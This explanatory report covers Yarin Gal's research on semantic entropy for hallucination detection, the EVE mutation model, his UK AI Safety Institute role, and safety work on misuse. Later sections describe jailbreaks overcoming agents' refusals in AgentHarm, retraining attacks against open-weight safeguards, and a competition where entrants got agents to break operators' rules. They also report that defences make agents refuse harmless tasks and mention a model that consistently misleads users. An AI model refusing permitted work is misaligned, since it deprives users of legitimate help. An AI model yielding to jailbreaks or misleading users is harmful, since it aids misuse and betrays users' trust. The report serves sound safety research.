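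For each claim, a language model then wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The method computed the entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. Suppose the claim is that someone was born in Leeds, and GPT-4's new answers to "Where were they born?" are Leeds, Hull and York. The groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04 nats. If all three new answers were Leeds, the entropy would be 0.

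Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than either alternative, one of which was to ask GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It was also more accurate until the system had discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims, after which a more elaborate way of asking the model was slightly better. The procedure is laborious because it requires 18 new answers for every claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. Most of its errors came from poorly targeted questions.

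### Confident mistakes, cost and circularity

A model that answers 1934 ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0 whether or not the bridge opened in 1934. The method therefore misses any error that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception in its training data or a systematic fault in its reasoning. It would also miss a model that had learned to mislead its users consistently. Farquhar told the University of Oxford that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. OATML recommends the method only for ruling out careless errors, and says users can be "moderately confident" of doing so.

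How much this matters depends on how many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these errors, which they call confabulations, make up a large share, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle learn to spot every kind of error. The comparison is weak evidence about the mix of errors, because the classifier was a basic model with a few hundred training examples and may have lost because it was poor.

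The grouping step itself makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model gave answers that included "1998" and "1 October 1998". The method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was none. It made the opposite mistake on a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

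OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. It considers five samples plenty, but comparing them also takes computation. The method compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, so ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, each in both directions. Gal called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher formerly at Oxford, noted the trade-off in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* but also thought the extra sampling worthwhile.

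Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, raised a different objection in a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. "Using an LLM to evaluate an LLM-based method does seem circular," she wrote in a passage quoted by Scimex, adding that it might introduce bias. In the main experiment, one language model wrote the answers, GPT-3.5 grouped them and GPT-4 marked them. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both confused two similar drugs, the method could look better than it was.

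Farquhar and colleagues had checked both steps against human judgements. GPT-3.5's judgements of entailment agreed well with those of human raters, and GPT-4 was the best of the automatic markers they compared with human marking. The biography test also avoids half of the problem, since the researchers labelled the claims themselves. These checks answer most of the objection for short answers to general questions. They are weaker evidence for specialist subjects, where a small difference in wording can change the meaning.

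### How the method has fared since

In medicine, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested the method on more than 1,600 questions from the British membership examinations in obstetrics and gynaecology, in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*. They took the questions from a private database so that the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Gal and Kossen co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent test. The journal version lists the Medical Research Council as its funder, so the study is not a credited output of the fellowship.

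GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answered about half of the questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 for distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones, close to the 2024 result. Perplexity, the comparison measure, had an AUROC of 0.62. It is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of its own answer, and it doesn't account for their meaning.

Three specialists then reviewed 105 of the questions. With their marking, semantic entropy scored 0.97 and perplexity 0.57. But they judged the grouping fully correct, with one meaning per group and no meaning split between groups, for only 30% of questions. This is compatible with the good agreement that Farquhar and colleagues found. If a program places each answer correctly 90% of the time, it will place all nine answers after the first correctly only about 39% of the time. A grouping with one misplaced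 answer still gives a useful entropy.

The figure of 0.97 is less reliable than it looks, because the specialists could see the groups as they marked, and the number of groups may have influenced them. Also, where all ten answers fell into one group, they accepted the group's meaning as correct for 90% of questions, but accepted the answer with the lowest perplexity for only 57%. The two figures should have been close, because that answer came from the same group. The result for the full set, 0.76, is the better guide to what a hospital could expect.

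Other researchers have worked on the method's main weaknesses. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by using a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy, which needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten. Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes, which *ShED-HD* (2025) describes, avoid repeated sampling altogether. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal state during a single answer to predict whether the semantic entropy would be high. It has to be trained, so it may lose some of the original method's advantage on unfamiliar questions.

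In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) object to how the method groups answers. The original program compares a new answer with only one member of each group, so the order of the answers can change the result. Suppose answer B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match each other. If A comes first, B joins it and C forms its own group, which gives an entropy of 0.64. If B comes first, all three form one group and the entropy is 0. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups and add a setting that controls how much rare meanings count. They report more stable estimates than earlier methods, especially with few samples.

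Neither more efficient sampling nor better grouping helps with confident mistakes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore combines the entropy with a second signal, from a classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct, in a single risk score. The classifier could catch a consistent error that leaves the entropy at 0, but training it requires answers already marked right or wrong, which the original method did not need.

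Semantic entropy remains a standard comparison. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes it in nearly its original form. It is harder to judge from the earlier results how useful semantic entropy is for the strongest current models. The version of GPT-4o in the women's health study dates from August 2024, and later models contain much more knowledge. If they guess less often, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones they repeat consistently, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

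### Predicting harmful mutations

The other credited output is EVE, an "evolutionary model of variant effect" published in 2021. The paper's acknowledgements list Gal's "Turing AI Fellowship (Phase 1)" and the grant number that the first cohort shared. Gal led the research with Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School. Other members of the team had funding from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the US National Institutes of Health and the drug company GSK, among others.

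A mutation can replace one amino acid in a protein with another, and for more than 98% of such variants nobody knows whether they cause disease. Earlier programs for predicting this were trained on variants that doctors had classified, but those labels are scarce and uneven in quality. EVE is instead trained on versions of the same protein from many species. If an amino acid almost never appears at some position in those versions, a mutation that puts it there is probably harmful.

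EVE estimates how probable a protein sequence is, given the sequences it has learned from, and compares the mutated human version with the normal one. A large drop in probability suggests the mutation is harmful. A second step groups the variants into probably harmful and probably benign clusters, and marks those in between as uncertain. Part of the network is Bayesian, so EVE used methods similar to the fellowship's, though it had little to do with the fellowship's plan for public challenges.

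The team used EVE to score more than 36 million variants in 3,219 disease genes, and offered evidence for classifying over 256,000 whose significance had been unknown. But when a patient had suspicious variants in several genes, a doctor still could not rely on such scores to tell which was the most serious. Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025), in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics*, point out that existing models work well within known disease genes, but their scores are not calibrated across all human proteins. Their model, popEVE, adds data on human genetic variation to the evolutionary record so that variants in different genes can be compared. Marks co-wrote the paper, but Gal did not.

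## How does Gal's work for the AI Safety Institute relate to the fellowship?

Gal joined the government as a research director in September 2023, when his fellowship had about a year left, and he held both positions for most or all of that time. Oxford has linked the job to expertise that the fellowship helped fund. Nothing published suggests that the fellowship paid for his government work.

### Gal's government posts

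Gal joined the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that assessed the risks of the most advanced AI models. The Taskforce's *First progress report*, dated 7 September 2023, records his appointment and notes that he would keep his associate professorship at Oxford. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament names him as the Taskforce's first research director.

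After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the government made the Taskforce a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Ian Hogarth, who chaired both, listed Gal as one of three research directors in *Third progress report* (2024), published in February. Gal still had the post in May, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and in June, when Oxford announced the semantic entropy paper. The post and the fellowship overlapped for at least about nine months, and for nearly thirteen if he stayed in the post until the fellowship ended on 30 September.

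Gal has since become an adviser, though it is unclear when. In a University of Oxford profile written in the first person, he calls himself an "Expert Advisor" to the AI Security Institute and a former research director. The institute took that name on 14 February 2025, so he must have revised the profile after that date. The institute's staff page still lists him as a research director, but it is undated, and Gal's own description is more likely to be current.

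Gal also writes that he founded the Safeguards team while at the Taskforce. The team tests whether people can get past the protections that developers build into their models. If he means the Taskforce itself rather than AISI, that was between September and November 2023. By February 2024, safeguards were one of AISI's four areas of testing, and Hogarth was advertising for someone to lead work on them. Xander Davies, who now leads the team, is also Gal's doctoral student at Oxford, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

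Oxford does not appear to have announced any change in Gal's posts in 2026. He was still leading OATML in January, when the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI Research Group Programme Manager* (2026) put the group's projects at more than £3 million in total. In August, the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) advertised another post in the group, running to October 2027 and covering hallucination and attacks on safeguards. Neither notice names a funder. Gal's profile still lists him as a Turing AI Fellow, although the award's listed end date has passed.

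### What connects the post to the fellowship

Oxford came closest to connecting the fellowship with Gal's work for the institute in its June 2024 news about the semantic entropy paper. After describing OATML's work on reliable generative models, it added: "Building on this expertise, Professor Gal now acts as Director of Research". The paper credits the fellowship, which therefore helped pay for some of that expertise. But Oxford wrote this nine months after the appointment, and the sentence does not explain why the government chose him.

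The 2023 announcements give other reasons for Gal's appointment, and neither mentions the fellowship. The Taskforce called him "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning". *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, published by his college, Christ Church, cites his work on Bayesian deep learning and a 2019 award for young innovators. His best-known work predates the fellowship.

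The Taskforce's spending was also separate from the fellowship's grant and is covered in the department's own accounts. Neither the government nor Oxford appears to have said that the fellowship led to Gal's appointment, released his time for it or paid for any work at AISI. They also have not explained how he divided his week between the two roles.

Gal's Oxford group, OATML, was moving towards AI safety at the same time. In May 2024, with the fellowship still running, the University of Oxford (2024) advertised a post in the group in "Foundational AI safety". Applicants needed experience with generative AI, along with Bayesian methods, security or general deep learning. The advert does not list a funder.

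### From mistakes to misuse

The fellowship's plan was about whether a model can indicate when it may be wrong. The Safeguards team asks whether developers can stop a model from helping someone do harm. Uncertainty estimates are of little use for this, because a model that gives a criminal accurate advice may be both confident and right, just as a doctor would want an eye-scan program to be.

Misuse also differs from accidental failures, such as a network making errors on images from a clinic's new camera, because a person trying to misuse a model looks for its weak points. A safeguard that works on most requests can still fail against someone who keeps trying. When AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024, it found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, could defeat their safeguards.

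### AgentHarm

Most tests of jailbreaks had used chatbots, which only produce text. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a search engine or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures whether agents will carry out harmful requests and whether they can finish them. Gal and four other authors were at AISI, and the other nine were at Gray Swan AI, a security company.

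The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories, which include fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism. Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about where to start, for a total of 440. The tools are imitations, so the agent can't send real emails or move real money. Every task also has a harmless counterpart. For example, the agent is told to order a forged passport in one harmful task and to report a lost one to a consulate in its counterpart.

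A program scores each attempt against a list of conditions written by hand. For the passport task, it checks whether the agent used all the necessary tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An attempt that partly succeeds gets partial credit, and the harm score is the average over all tasks. The benchmark records refusals separately. An attack that stops a model from refusing but leaves it unable to finish the task will lower the refusal rate without raising the harm score much.

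| Model (2024) | Harm score, plain request | Refused | Harm score, with jailbreak | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

Mistral's model complied with almost every request even without a jailbreak. The other three refused many plain requests, but a single general-purpose jailbreak overcame most of their refusals. The jailbreak did not make them less competent. On the harmful tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on harmless versions of the tasks.

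These scores overstate what the agents could have done in the real world. Andriushchenko and colleagues made the tasks fairly easy, and the imitation tools make them even easier. The benchmark also uses only English and allows the attacker only one message, so it could understate the risk from someone who speaks another language or sends more than one message.

Researchers were still using AgentHarm in 2026, often to compare defences. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* found that every defence it tested made agents refuse more of the harmless tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) therefore combines the two sides in one number, the harmonic mean of the score on harmless tasks, *b*, and one minus the harm score, *h*:

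HS = 2b(1 − h) / (b + 1 − h)

Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on harmless tasks and 0.5 on harmful ones, for a combined score of 0.62. If a defence cuts the harm score to 0.1 but also lowers the harmless score to 0.5, the combined score is 0.64. The agent is much safer, but the combined score barely rises because the agent has become less useful. A defence that made the agent refuse everything would bring the combined score to 0.

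The software around a model can greatly change how often it refuses harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 on harmful and harmless agent tasks. Without an explicit safety step, neither model refused any of the harmful tasks. With a step that required a safety check and allowed refusal, they refused more than 90% of them and still completed nearly all the harmless ones. In 2024, GPT-4o had refused about half of AgentHarm's plain requests.

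It is hard to say how much newer models have improved on AgentHarm. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes two recent frontier models as having strong built-in refusal, but it tested each on only 25 harmful tasks, so a single task changes the rate by four percentage points. It also presented the tools as text instead of running them in AISI's software, so its results cannot be compared with those in the 2024 table.

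### Deep Ignorance

AgentHarm measures safeguards that developers add to a finished model. These are especially fragile in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Earlier methods of making these models resist retraining failed within several hundred training steps, and often much sooner. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Gal was the senior author, and the team came from AISI, Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

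They removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. First, a program checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept those containing fewer than two, which were more than 91% of the total. The stricter version of the filter deleted all the rest. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, sent those documents to a small classifier that could keep the harmless ones. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

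The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so a raw score can overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

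The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. The team then retrained them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, one of those earlier safeguards, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

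The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. That was a larger attack than earlier studies had tried, but a company or a government could easily carry it out. The result so far shows that filtering makes misuse harder, but not how much harder it would be for a determined group.

O'Brien and colleagues report other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, for instance from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods worked best together, but no combination withstood every attack.
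- The questions test factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.
- Teaching the models false biology, in the hope of making them harder still to retrain, gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

The first limit may matter less than it seems, because a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model. The limit could even help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since the company could give only vetted scientists access to a database of the missing material.

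Later work has mostly supported the approach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far for open-weight models, and finds that removing viral proteins from protein models' training data selectively weakened them on viruses. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. To match an unfiltered model, their model needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as one protected by filtering alone.

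*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection and includes experiments on O'Brien and colleagues' own models. It argues that how much a model knows is separate from how quickly it can relearn, so developers cannot infer tamper resistance from a test showing that the model lacks the knowledge. They have to measure resistance by retraining the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

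### Open tests in both periods

AgentHarm's public tasks and the *Deep Ignorance* models are free for other researchers to use, like the eye-scan benchmarks and Shifts before them. A competition to attack AI agents, which the University of Oxford lists among Gal's papers, is closer still to the fellowship's planned challenges. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their operators' rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about 3%. The organisers turned the results into a benchmark. Entrants to Gal's planned challenges would have contributed better models instead of attacks.

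The resemblance is weak evidence that the fellowship shaped the later work. Shared benchmarks are normal in machine learning, and Gal is not among the four people listed as core contributors to AgentHarm. AgentHarm appeared in October 2024, just after the fellowship ended, and there is no funder in its acknowledgements, so it is not credited to the fellowship. *Deep Ignorance* appeared ten months later.

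Work on misuse also limits what researchers can share. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept 30% of their tasks private so that they could test future models on tasks that had not leaked into training data. Anyone can download the *Deep Ignorance* models, but researchers have to apply for access to the collection of biology papers the team used to retrain them.
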